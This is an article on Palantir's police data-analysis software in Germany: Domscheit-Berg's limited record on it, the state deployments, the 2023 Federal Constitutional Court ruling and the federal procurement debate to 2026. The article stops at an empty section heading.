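# Anke Domscheit-Berg's criticism of Palantir and automated police data analysis in Germany

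## Palantir software in German police forces, and Domscheit-Berg's role in digital policy

Police forces in several German states use software from the US company Palantir Technologies to search multiple databases at once, rather than one at a time as before. Police chiefs who use it say it finds in minutes what once took days. Critics object that its searches include people who are not suspected of anything, and that it makes the police dependent on a foreign supplier. The politicians who have objected include Anke Domscheit-Berg, who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for The Left (Die Linke) from October 2017 to March 2025.

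Domscheit-Berg, born in East Germany in 1968, came to politics from the technology business. She worked as a consultant at Accenture and McKinsey, and from 2008 to 2011 as a lobbyist for Microsoft in Germany. She left the Greens for the Pirate Party in 2012, chaired its Brandenburg branch for about a year and quit the party in 2014. In 2017 she entered parliament on The Left's list, though she did not join the party until 2021. She did not stand again in 2025.

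Domscheit-Berg worked on digital policy in parliament, and the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) lists her as The Left's only full member of the digital committee. That seat gave her a say on police software, but not the lead. In November 2023 the centre-right CDU/CSU tabled a motion to give the federal police forces Palantir's software, and the interior committee took charge of it. The digital committee only advised, and The Left's rapporteur was Martina Renner, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024), the record of the public hearing on the motion. One of Domscheit-Berg's older demands concerns the interior ministry. She wants the Federal Office for Information Security to be independent of it, because the ministry's interest in the intelligence services' work can conflict with the office's job of making systems secure.

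### Sixteen states, sixteen police laws

The German constitution leaves policing mainly to the sixteen states. Each state runs its own force, buys its own software and passes its own police act, which governs how officers prevent threats to public safety. A federal code governs criminal investigations nationwide. The federal government also has its own police forces with narrower tasks, chiefly the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt) and the Federal Police (Bundespolizei), which guards borders and railways. Whether those two should also get Palantir's software has been disputed since 2023.

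Germany has no single Palantir system and no single law authorising its use. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia rely on section 23(6) of the state's police act, as the civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2022) noted in its constitutional complaint against the provision. Hesse has a separate provision in its own act. A judgment against one state's provision leaves those of other states in force. In February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found provisions in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional, but North Rhine-Westphalia's was not among them (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

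Data is also fragmented within each force. Klaus Teufele of the Bavarian criminal police office described to the Bundestag databases that had developed separately, in different formats. Officers had to query them one by one and compare the results by hand. "The police only know after days what the police know," he wrote. Roland Wagner, deputy police chief of Hesse, gave the committee the example German police cite most often. Several databases held information about Anis Amri before he drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, but nobody connected it. Police also complain about the volume of data. Wagner's special unit against child sexual abuse had 8,700 active cases, with an average of 3.2 terabytes of data each.

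### From separate databases to a web of links

The Palantir product on which the German police systems build is Gotham. Its work starts well before any officer types in a name, when technicians connect the source databases. The interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg went through them one by one in a reply to opposition members, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025). Four kinds of data were to flow in continuously:

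- incident records, meaning whatever officers write down about a call-out or a complaint;
- case files from larger investigations;
- the police information systems, with wanted persons, stolen goods, prisoners, fingerprints and DNA profiles;
- messages exchanged with other German forces.

Officers could add data for a particular case, such as phone location data, the contents of seized phones and computers, saved internet data, or entries from the registers of residents, vehicles and weapons. Data from bugged homes and covert computer searches were to be excluded.

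The software then converts these records into a common form. heise online's *Missing link* explains the underlying model, which Palantir calls an ontology. It consists of types of object (a person, a thing, an event), their properties (a name, a number plate, a date) and types of link between objects (such as "knows", "driver", "witness" or "suspect"). A written traffic report, for example, becomes two drivers, two cars and one event, connected by labelled links. If one of the cars also appears in a burglary file, both files are linked to that car.

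The officer searches only after that. According to DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025), entering a name brings up the person's age, address, fines and criminal record within seconds. The system also shows connections as a network, which the officer can follow from one object to the next.

Wagner told the Bundestag committee that the analysis does not gather data and that the police merely evaluate what they already lawfully hold. Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte answered that it generates knowledge about people that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Both descriptions are accurate. The analysis adds no new records, but it reveals connections that no one had drawn. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor nominated by the Social Democrats, argued that it therefore amounts to a fresh collection of findings and needs its own legal authority.

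Writing for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) point out in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* that software of this kind builds its own new database and re-evaluates it with every change. By their account, it processes bystanders' data even when no officer is searching. According to the journalist Peteranderl (2025), in *Das Überwachungsimperium*, as of August 2025 German forces had not adopted the scoring software that Palantir sells elsewhere to estimate who might turn violent or reoffend.

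### A witness in someone else's search

The following case is invented. In 2021 Maria K. sees two cars collide in Kassel, one of them driven by Jonas R. She waits for the police and gives an officer her name, address and mobile number. Four years later the police receive a tip that R. is preparing an attack, and an officer searches for his name. The screen shows R., his car, his flat and the collision, and a line labelled "witness" connects the collision to Maria K. Clicking on her name brings up whatever else the connected databases hold: a burglary she reported in 2019, and a flatmate with a conviction for illegal possession of a weapon.

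The officer now has a path from R. to a man with a weapons conviction. Each step is accurate, but the connection is a coincidence. A careful officer will see that and move on, but one with very little time to prevent an attack may want to look at the flat first, and Maria K. may never find out why.

The search affects Maria K.'s rights even if the officer never clicks on her name. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of anyone whose personal data go into it. Informational self-determination is the constitutional right to decide, in principle, whether one's data are disclosed and how they are used. How serious the interference is and what can justify it are separate questions.

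Real databases contain many people like her. Ulrich Kelber, then federal data protection commissioner, reminded the Bundestag committee that the police store data on witnesses, people who file complaints and victims of sexual offences, in some cases with transcripts of their interviews. Peteranderl reports that police in Hesse at first used their system for burglaries too, and that the data they analysed included data on accident witnesses.

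The Baden-Württemberg bill would have barred the incident data of uninvolved persons from the analysis. Such a filter works only if each record is labelled with the person's role, and in its reply to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg the ministry promised filtering only as far as the labelling had progressed. Hesse seems to have chosen a weaker remedy. Kurz and colleagues, relying on research by the public broadcasters NDR and WDR, write that after the 2023 ruling the police kept feeding in the same range of data and merely hid some of the hits from officers. In the invented case, officers would no longer see Maria K.'s data, but it would remain in the system.

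### Four states, four starting dates

Hesse's police were the first in Germany to use Palantir software, in a system called hessenDATA. Official papers, including one from the Hessischer Landtag, date the start of its use to 2017, while Peteranderl dates a test to 2017 and regular operation to 2018. The difference matters because the state parliament passed a specific legal basis for the software only on 4 July 2018, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*.

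North Rhine-Westphalia's system, DAR (short for cross-database research and analysis), has supported investigations since May 2022. Earlier dates given in some accounts generally refer to its purchase.

Bavaria advertised its contract across Europe in January 2021. Thirteen companies applied and three met the minimum requirements. One of the three declined to make a binding offer, and another withdrew because it could not yet meet several criteria. Teufele told the Bundestag committee that Palantir's bid was the most capable and the most economical. That may be true, but according to his own written statement, no other bidder remained by the end. The contract dates from March 2022. The Bavarian system, VeRA, ran as a test from 2022 and entered regular operation at the end of 2024. Bavaria had agreed with the federal interior ministry to write the contract so that other states and the federal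 government could buy under it without holding their own tender.

Baden-Württemberg signed its contract for Palantir software on 20 March 2025, one day before the deadline after which the list price was due to rise markedly, and committed about €25 million over five years. On 30 July, four months after signing, the government sent the parliamentary groups a draft of the necessary legal provision. In September 2025 it was planning to start using the software in the second quarter of 2026. Hesse and Bavaria had also begun before passing the necessary legislation. Hesse was testing its system in 2017, the year before it passed its law. Two years after Bavaria signed its contract, Löffelmann told the Bundestag committee that Bavaria's legislation was still under way.

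### How often the police use it, and what they credit it with

Critics most often cite a figure from Hesse. Kurz and colleagues, again drawing on the NDR and WDR research, put the use of hessenDATA at 15,000 times a year, or about 60 times per working day. They conclude that it has become an everyday tool and is no longer used only for the grave dangers specified in the law. heise online's *Palantir* gives 15,000 as an upper limit and adds that 2,000 officers have access.

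The inference is plausible, but the number alone is not enough to establish it. With 2,000 officers, 15,000 uses a year average seven or eight per officer, and one terrorism investigation can easily require dozens of searches. A breakdown of the uses by purpose would settle the matter.

In answer to questions from the Green state politician Benjamin Adjei, Bavaria disclosed that its police used VeRA almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025. Ministers had justified the purchase by citing terrorist attacks and similar threats, but more than twenty of those uses had other purposes, such as protecting property. According to heise online, the Bavarian interior ministry replied that the law's list of offences expressly covers property of significant value. The police were therefore apparently acting within the statute, which allows more than the public case for the software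 suggested. Bavaria has about twice as many inhabitants as Hesse but recorded roughly a hundredth of the uses, a difference so large that the two forces may not be counting the same thing.

According to a document on the transparency platform FragDenStaat, Palantir's products in Hesse prevented one Islamist attack and a large number of serious crimes. The attack is presumably the one Wagner described to the Bundestag. In November 2017, the Federal Criminal Police Office passed on a warning about a 17-year-old in Eschwege. The police seized 25 social media accounts containing almost 250,000 chat messages, or about 100,000 printed pages. Using hessenDATA, five investigators and two interpreters organized the material within three days. It pointed to test explosions and contact with a British extremist. A search then turned up explosives and a video claiming responsibility, and the youth confessed.

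Wagner's second case concerns a network of child abusers that police in North Rhine-Westphalia had uncovered. Two suspects said nothing, and the child could not say when the abuse had happened. Officers in Hesse ran data from 61 seized items through the system and found that both men's devices had been in range of a wireless network with the same name at the same time. Location data in photographs placed that network on Mallorca, and emails and hotel bookings confirmed the trip. Following other leads from the same analysis, police removed a one-year-old foster child from another offender two weeks after the child was placed with him.

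These are serious achievements, and Wagner's claim that the work would have taken far longer by hand is easy to believe. In both cases, however, the police already had suspects, and the decisive material came from accounts and devices seized from them. These cases show how well the software sorts large amounts of evidence, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it performs the disputed function, the permanent linking of general police records that include witnesses and victims.

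The attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich in September 2024 comes closer. Alexander Poitz, deputy chairman of a police union, said that automated analysis had helped officers trace movements and anticipate what would come next. DW lists the case among the roughly one hundred Bavarian uses. Poitz's brief account does not identify the databases that supplied the decisive link. Ruf told the Bundestag hearing that such stories were anecdotal and that nobody had demonstrated the software's effectiveness. Wagner's written statement gave many more such examples, which would be evidence against the charge that successes are rare but would not show how many searches produce nothing useful.

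## The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of February 2023

On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court decided two constitutional complaints together, one against Hesse's police act (1 BvR 1547/19) and one against Hamburg's act on police data (1 BvR 2634/20). People can bring such a complaint if they believe a law or an official act violates their basic rights. Any state that wants its police to use automated data analysis must now ensure that its law complies with this judgment.

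### The complainants and the two provisions

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights, or GFF) organised both cases with partner groups. In Hesse the complainants included the lawyer Seda Basay-Yildiz, the internet-industry representative Klaus Landefeld and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service has monitored since her youth. In Hamburg, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, they were the defence lawyer Britta Eder, an activist and several journalists. Both complaints had also challenged other powers, including the use of state spyware, but only data analysis remained in these proceedings by the hearing in December 2022.

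The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), the German original of the judgment, reproduces section 25a of the Hesse act and section 49 of the Hamburg act, which Hamburg copied from Hesse with small changes. Both allowed police to analyse stored personal data "in justified individual cases" on either of two grounds. The first was to prevent crimes on the long list of offences that also governs phone tapping. The second was to avert threats to the state, to life, limb or liberty, or to valuable property. The court reviewed only the crime-prevention ground, which did not require any danger to exist yet.

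Hesse's police also relied mostly on the crime prevention ground. At the hearing, the state's interior ministry said that police used hessenDATA in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 for crime prevention and 2,000 to avert danger. These figures supply part of the breakdown missing from the annual totals that critics cite. They do not show how serious the suspected crimes were, but six in seven uses required no identified danger. Hamburg had never used its provision and had not tried to build a platform.

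Hesse's government argued that the complainants exaggerated the intrusion. It stressed that the software worked only on data the police lawfully held, a point Wagner later made in the Bundestag, and that only trained officers with graded access rights could use it. Hamburg went further and compared the automated search to an officer looking into a file. It also said that its parliament had rejected "predictive policing", the use of software to forecast crimes or offenders, and had replaced the word "analysis" in the draft with "interpretation" to make that clear.

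Hesse's data protection commissioner told the court that section 25a was unconstitutional, contradicting the state government. The act required the police to consult him before setting up or significantly changing the system. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, he reported that they had consulted him only in 2019 and were still running hessenDATA on five general orders from that period.

### Why reusing old data is a new intrusion

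The German constitution does not explicitly mention a right to informational self-determination. The Federal Constitutional Court derives it from the general right of personality, which rests on personal freedom and human dignity. A statute may restrict the right if the restriction serves a legitimate purpose and is proportionate. The court agreed with the states that preventing serious crime is a legitimate purpose, that the software helps, and that no milder method would yield the same findings. The main dispute was whether the grounds for using the software were weighty enough to justify the intrusion.

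The court relied partly on purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may serve another only with a separate legal justification. An authority may reuse its data for the same task and to protect the same interests, and may treat them as a simple lead without showing a new danger. Police may use data from intrusive measures for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. The data must also offer a specific starting point for an investigation. The rule is stricter for data from bugged homes and covert computer searches, where every new use requires an acute or at least an identifiable danger. In its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), the Federal Constitutional Court added that police must in principle delete data once the case for which they collected them has ended and the purpose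 has been achieved.

This protection does little for Maria K., the witness in the invented Kassel case. Using her details years later to prevent an attack changes their purpose, but noting a witness's address is such a mild intrusion that the police could easily justify collecting it again. She is troubled instead by the link to her flatmate and to a suspect, which is information no officer ever collected.

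The court had developed purpose limitation when people did most of the reviewing and linking of records, and the labour involved limited how much they could find out. Automated analysis software is designed to remove that limit. It can produce profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could, and it can create suspicions where none existed. The court therefore treated the analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification. Hamburg's comparison of the analysis to an officer opening a file fails for this reason, although the court agreed that combining information from several sources is ordinary police work.

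### What makes an analysis more or less intrusive

The severity of this separate intrusion depends on the design of the law, including how much data the police may analyse, where it comes from and whom it concerns. The intrusion is more severe if the platform takes in whole databases automatically, is connected to the internet, or holds records on people who gave the police no reason for suspicion. It is less severe if officers must add files by hand for each case, if the law excludes biometric data, or if only a few people have access. The court also counted in the police's favour that the software checks most people's data within seconds and that nothing further happens to them if there is no match.

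The method of analysis also affects how serious the intrusion is. Comparing a known name with stored records is the mildest form. An open search, which starts without a suspect and looks for statistical anomalies, is much more intrusive because only the processing itself connects a person to a danger. Automated ratings of a person's dangerousness are more intrusive still, as are self-learning systems, whose results even the police may be unable to check. A search that only identifies dangerous places is generally less serious.

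The more serious the intrusion, the more the law must demand before officers may begin. The Federal Constitutional Court set out these combinations:

| Weight of the analysis | Danger the law must require | Interests it must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | At least an identifiable danger | Particularly weighty ones, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | An identifiable danger | Interests of considerable weight |
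| Less serious (alternative) | Less than an identifiable danger may do | Particularly weighty ones |
| No deeper insight than slow manual work would give, or places only | Purpose limitation alone may do | No separate requirement |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts showing what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved, at least well enough for the police to direct the measure at them. General experience is not enough, but the police need not yet know exactly how the harm would come about. In the serious category, property counts only if it is something like vital infrastructure. Bavaria's interior ministry defended some uses of its own system with a broader term, "property of significant value", though Bavaria's law was not before the court.

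A legislature can choose a lower threshold only if it grants narrower powers, and it must set the essential limits in the statute. Parliament itself must decide which databases may be included in the platform and how far this may happen automatically. It must rule out self-learning systems, restrict the degree of automation and exclude data from bugged homes and covert computer searches. The police administration may fill in technical details if it documents and publishes them. The court required publication because people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so they do not sue, and the administrative courts have no opportunity to clarify vague wording.

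### A narrow search and a broad one

Suppose a law allows automated analysis of only two databases, one of wanted persons and one of people suspected of serious crimes. An officer enters the name of Jonas R., the driver from the Kassel collision, and the program only shows any matches. The officer could have learned the same from two separate queries. Under the court's approach, this analysis adds little or no further interference with fundamental rights, so compliance with purpose limitation may be enough, though the officer would still need some reason to search.

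Now suppose the officer has no name to search for. The program goes through every incident report, seized phone and location record in the state, looks for people whose contacts and movements resemble those of past attackers, and ranks them by dangerousness. Maria K. is among the people it processes. Nearly every aggravating factor is present, so the law would have to require an identifiable danger to life or something comparable. A search that begins without a particular person in mind would rarely meet that standard, because the police would have to know roughly whom they are after.

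DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that a Hessian official at the hearing described the arrest of a suspected cash-machine bomber after hessenDATA showed that a certain car had been near several crime scenes. The police had no name, but they knew when and where a series of crimes had taken place. Whether such a search is proportionate depends on details missing from this account, especially whose data the program had to search to find the car.

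### Why both laws failed

The Hesse and Hamburg provisions gave police very broad powers with a low threshold for using them. Neither provision listed the databases that police could use or distinguished suspects from witnesses and victims. Hesse fed its entire case-management system into the platform, including complaints and accident reports. When the judges asked about uninvolved people, the ministry replied that nobody in that system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because being recorded there made a person involved.

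Mobile phone data raised the same problem on a larger scale. To learn who was near a crime scene, police can request the records of all phones that used a given radio cell. The federal data protection commissioner told the court that one such query yields around 100,000 pieces of data. Police in Hesse had two years of this data available. The state's ministry said they included it only when acting to avert a danger. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that the law must set out such a limit clearly. The court had reason to be wary of relying on police practice, because everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling their data by origin.

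The provisions left the choice of methods equally open. Hesse's representatives stressed that the police used no artificial intelligence, but the wording would have allowed it, along with open searches and ratings of individuals. Hamburg's change from "analysis" to "interpretation" made no discernible difference. The court judged both laws by what they permitted. This is the sounder test, though it may seem hard on a police force that had held back, because a ministry can change its practice overnight without asking parliament, and the people affected would probably not notice.

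The only remaining limit was the phrase "justified individual cases". Hesse's police said they applied it as a two-step test, which required facts suggesting that someone had committed a listed crime and then a forecast that similar crimes would follow. The court thought this could be a starting point for a narrower law. But the act did not contain the test, and the police did not apply it strictly. For certain fields of crime they assumed that further offences were coming, and they routinely treated everything on the platform as suitable for every case. The list of offences was also a problem, because it included preparatory acts that are punishable before anyone is in danger.

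### The result and its limits

The court declared Hamburg's crime-prevention ground void. Hamburg's police had no plans to use it in the near future, so nothing was lost. In Hesse, where officers relied on the power every day, the judges let it continue until the state passed a new law, and until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In the meantime it was subject to strict conditions:

- Specific facts had to suggest that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, from a shorter list than before.
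- The circumstances had to make similar crimes likely, and these had to threaten life, limb or the security of the state.
- Officers had to explain in writing, for each case, why the conditions were met and why the particular data were suitable.
- Data from phone tapping, traffic-data requests, undercover officers, long-term observation and similarly serious measures had to stay out, as did data from bugged homes and covert computer searches.

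The danger ground remained in force in both states, but the court did not approve it. The complainants had not argued their objections to it in enough detail for the judges to consider them. For the same reason, the court did not decide whether the laws respected purpose limitation, whether people had adequate legal remedies, or whether the safeguards were sufficient for artificial intelligence. It also left open whether a law that requires an identifiable danger must limit the data and methods as well. A state could therefore raise its threshold and claim that it need not narrow anything else.

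Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) overstated the decision in its headline. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down one ground for automated analysis in each of two statutes, but did not ban such analysis or review Palantir as a supplier. The judgment mentions Gotham as part of the facts. The court came closest to the question of suppliers in a single sentence on self-learning systems, where it warned that software from private actors or foreign states carries a risk of undetected manipulation or access by third parties. It did not find that this had happened in Hesse. Critics of Palantir can cite that warning, but not as a verdict on the company.

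North Rhine-Westphalia's law was not part of the case either. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Moini, 2022) had challenged it on behalf of six complainants on 5 October 2022, and that complaint was still pending when the court ruled on Hesse and Hamburg.

### How the complainants and the detectives read it

Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. In *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, GFF accepts that the court did not prohibit data mining in principle and stresses the strict conditions it set. GFF also reads the ruling as confirming that such analysis is "a wholly new level of intrusion" and always a serious one. That is right for laws as broad as Hesse's and Hamburg's, but it goes too far as a general statement, because the court's scheme depends on some analyses being much less serious than others.

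The Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (BDK), an association of detectives, instead emphasized what the judgment allowed. In BDK's *Automatisierte Datenauswertung* (2023), published the next day, its chairman Dirk Peglow said the court had found automated analysis for preventing serious crime to be permissible. He urged all states to pass suitable laws quickly, saying that waiting could no longer excuse leaving detectives to work as they had twenty years earlier. BDK's *Keine Palantire für die Polizei* (2023), an editorial two weeks later, set out the interim restrictions and repeated the demand. The court had found such analysis permissible only under conditions, which the two laws it had just rejected did not meet. It explained what a legislature must do to introduce the software but did not require any state to introduce it.

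In *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, called for both police and intelligence services to observe the constitutional requirements for automated data analysis. More than three years after the ruling, Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, found it hard to understand why legislatures made so little use of the court's detailed advice on reducing the intrusion, especially by choosing which databases to include. The Hesse case suggests one explanation. The police wanted the complete case-management system because it contained information too new to appear anywhere else, but it also held the data of witnesses, victims and people who had merely reported a crime.

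## What Domscheit-Berg said about Palantir, and the replies

The judgment gave opponents of the software a detailed standard to argue from, but it is unclear whether Domscheit-Berg ever used it in public. A search of Bundestag papers and press coverage found no statement by her on Palantir, hessenDATA, North Rhine-Westphalia's DAR, the 2023 ruling or the plan to give the software to the federal police. The search did not properly cover her podcast, her Mastodon posts or the archives of heise online and the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, so she may well have commented there. Until such a comment is found, the case for calling her a critic of Palantir rests on how her party voted.

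### A debate and a vote

Martina Renner, rather than Domscheit-Berg, spoke for The Left on 1 December 2023, when the Bundestag first debated the CDU/CSU motion on Palantir's software for the federal police, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 142. Sitzung* (2023). Renner attacked the motion as lobbying for a company that had received start-up money from the CIA, and demanded that the government disclose such firms' ties to parties and public authorities. She also said that Europol, the EU's police agency, had tried the system and found no practical benefit.

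Renner did not discuss the rights of people in police databases or, apart from the remark about the CIA, dependence on a foreign supplier. Her remarks therefore give little basis for guessing that Domscheit-Berg, whose party she spoke for, objected to Palantir on civil-rights or sovereignty grounds.

The vote is better evidence. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2024) records that on 12 June 2024 The Left voted to reject the motion in all four committees that dealt with it, including the digital committee. A list from early 2025 shows Domscheit-Berg as The Left's only full member of the digital committee, so she probably cast that vote. But the record gives votes only by party, and a deputy could have stood in for her. The vote also doesn't show her reasons. The Social Democrats and the Greens voted against the motion too, and their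 speakers had wanted the state to obtain a different product, which Renner had not asked for.

Domscheit-Berg's older demand that the Federal Office for Information Security be independent of the interior ministry is a little more relevant. It concerns a conflict of interest inside the German government and doesn't by itself support any conclusion about Palantir, though someone who holds that view might well want an independent office to inspect police software.

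The search found no civil-rights or sovereignty argument from Domscheit-Berg, and no reply to her from the police, a minister or Palantir. Other members of parliament made both kinds of argument in the December debate, and the replies below respond to them.

### Objections to the analysis and objections to the supplier

Speakers in the debate often mixed objections to Palantir with objections to automated data analysis, though only the latter would still apply if the police bought their software from another company.

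Marcel Emmerich of the Greens made the plainest civil-rights argument, that software is only as good as its data and that innocent people can come under suspicion if police data are distorted, incomplete or wrong. This risk exists with any supplier. In the invented case of Maria K., an open-source program or one from a Munich company would link her, a witness, to the driver Jonas R. just as Gotham does, as long as the police gave it the same incident records. The case suggests that Emmerich put the point too weakly, because every record about her is correct and the connection is still misleading. Limits on the data and the methods would help her, whoever supplied the software.

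Emmerich also complained that Bavaria's police were testing their system with real people's data, and that the state's data protection commissioner had learned of the test from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. The commissioner strongly doubted that the test had a legal basis. A new law could provide one without any change to the software.

Both Emmerich and the Social Democrat Sebastian Hartmann overstated parts of their case. Emmerich spoke of algorithms deciding people's fates, but in the German systems officers follow the links and decide what to do about them. Hartmann called the product an "unconstitutional solution", although the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled only on statutes.

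Hartmann's main argument was that sovereignty requires the police to be able to trace how the software arrived at a result and to know where their data go. In his view, they could do both with companies under German jurisdiction but neither with Palantir. He concluded that the federal government should look for its software among German firms.

German jurisdiction does not guarantee traceable results, since a German company can keep its code secret just as an American one can. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that the sovereignty problem arises whatever the supplier's home country, because proprietary systems change police work from within. Emmerich's proposal avoids this difficulty better than Hartmann's because he wanted the state to develop and control its own software, independent of any manufacturer. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen,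 abhängiger Staat*, calls for open systems that independent bodies can check and that are subject only to European law.

How much a change of product would achieve depends on the objection:

| Objection | Commercial product from a European company | Open-source product under state control |
|---|---|---|
| Searches draw in uninvolved people | No help | No help |
| Nobody can trace how a result came about | Helps only if the company discloses how the program works | Helps, if the police have staff who can read the code |
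| The supplier is subject to foreign law | Helps | Helps |
| The police cannot easily change supplier | Little help | Helps in part, since retraining and moving the data still take time |

Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff argue that bureaucratic friction can serve as a check on the state and that efficient software can remove it. They make this point about proprietary systems, but an open-source program that saved officers as much time would have the same effect. The Federal Constitutional Court's remarks on the labour of manual searching reflect a similar concern.

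### Speed, servers and the lack of an alternative

Supporters of the software reply first that the police cannot wait. Stefan Heck, speaking for the CDU/CSU, said that each day without action put national security at needlessly higher risk. At the expert hearing in April 2024, Dirk Peglow of the detectives' association said that, from a practitioner's point of view, the interior minister's decision to stop the federal system was astonishing. He expected it to considerably affect German police's ability to analyse data, according to BDK (2024).

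There was little dispute that the police needed a tool of this kind. Hartmann told Heck that he agreed with him entirely on internal security and that federal and state authorities had to be able to evaluate large amounts of data. Emmerich also wanted good analysis tools. They disagreed with Heck about whether the police could wait for a different product, which depends on how much harm the delay was causing.

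Christian Wirth, of the far-right AfD, cited recent arrests in support of such software. Police had just arrested two teenagers on suspicion of planning a lorry attack on a Christmas market in Leverkusen, and a young Iraqi in a separate case. Wirth complained that Germany had needed foreign intelligence services to alert it to the plots. Software that links existing police records can connect a tip to other information once the tip arrives, but it cannot supply a warning that is missing from those records, so the arrests are weak evidence for buying it.

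Europol's experience is not strong evidence against buying it either. Europol mainly supports national forces and pools the data they send, so a tool that did little for Europol might still help a state force with millions of its own incident records. Such a tool helped police in Hesse with a child-abuse investigation.

Baden-Württemberg's interior minister cited experts instead. After a hearing in the state parliament, he said that in his impression none of them had rejected Palantir's software outright, and that they had agreed the police needed such an instrument or should at least be allowed one (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). This is the minister's own summary. The second point is a reply to people who oppose all automated analysis, but not to those who want the police to get the software from another supplier.

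The replies are stronger on where the data go. Hartmann claimed that Palantir was less interested in programming for Germany than in getting the data, but he offered no evidence for this in his speech. Wirth answered that a Fraunhofer institute, part of a large German research organisation, had examined the software thoroughly and found neither a black box nor a back door. Such an examination makes a hidden outflow of data less likely, at least in the version the institute saw. Supporters also point out that the systems run on police servers in Germany, which makes an outflow harder still.

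Neither safeguard removes the dependence on Palantir. A police force can keep every record on its own servers and still need the company to repair the program, adapt it to a new law or supply the next version. The location of the servers also makes no difference to Maria K., because the police would be analysing her data in Germany in either case.

The last reply is that no equal alternative exists. Wirth predicted that a German system would take years and doubted that it would match Palantir's. Hartmann, who spoke before him, had said that German companies were already working with the intelligence services, but he named none and did not compare their products with Gotham. Palantir was the only bidder left at the end of Bavaria's tender, which supports Wirth's view for the time of the purchase but does not show what rivals could offer later.

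Even if Wirth was right, the longer a police force uses Palantir's finished product while waiting for a better alternative, the more it may have to undo when one arrives. Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) describes the choice as a dilemma for police forces with complicated IT and growing pressure to evaluate data faster. A ready-made platform relieves that pressure, but it can tie the police to a supplier, its technology and the structures that develop around both.

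By September 2026 the reply had changed in Hesse, the state that had used the software longest. Rath (2026) reported in *Umstrittene Polizei-Software* that the state's interior minister, the Christian Democrat Poseck, was ready to give up Palantir but said the rival program still had to improve. His condition supports the claim that Palantir's product was still ahead, but his readiness to switch shows that a minister responsible for its daily use no longer considered it irreplaceable. That is a considerable concession to critics who object to the supplier, but critics of the analysis itself gain nothing from it unless Hesse also restricts the records that the new program may search.

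## Federal adoption and the new state laws, 2023 to 2026

While Hesse's interior minister was considering a second supplier, the federal police forces still had no first one.

### From Bundes-VeRA to a new government

In 2023 the federal interior ministry, under the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser, decided against Bundes-VeRA, the planned federal version of Bavaria's system. The CDU/CSU, then in opposition, introduced motion 20/9495 in November to reverse the decision, and the interior committee questioned experts about it on 22 April 2024.

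Löffelmann argued at the hearing that the analysis needs its own legal authority. If so, buying the software as the motion proposed would not have entitled the federal forces to run it on their records. The motion failed in the committees in June 2024.

A few months later the government itself asked for new digital powers in its security package of autumn 2024. According to *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen*, a motion by the Greens (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), deputies from the three governing parties thought the drafts too loose. They required the ministry, before using the powers, to set out in a regulation how it could do so lawfully. The Bundestag also asked the government to do without manufacturers such as Palantir. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, then rejected the laws because they did not go far enough. The Greens helped write the changes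 and view them favourably. By their account, the federal forces ended 2024 without the powers because state governments wanted broader ones, not because parliament had refused them.

In March 2025 the Bundesrat called for a shared analysis platform as an interim solution, over the objections of some states. Domscheit-Berg left the Bundestag the same month and had no vote on the bills that followed. There is no evidence that she influenced them.

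The new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt of the Bavarian CSU, wants Palantir's software for the Federal Police, according to IMI, an anti-militarist group that campaigns against such technology. But when deputies of The Left asked in 2026 whether the federal government (Bundesregierung) ruled out buying from Palantir, it replied in *Softwareankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2026) that it was neither for nor against any particular software and would decide case by case.

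According to the same answer, the plan has changed. The federal and state police forces are modernising their IT together in a programme called P20, which decided at the start of 2026 to assemble its analysis tools from separate modules. These would include existing products, in-house developments and possibly purchases. As of July 2026, the programme had not assessed any product fully enough to buy it. A federal copy of Bavaria's system now looks less likely, although a Palantir module would still fit the plan.

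### What the 2026 bills would allow

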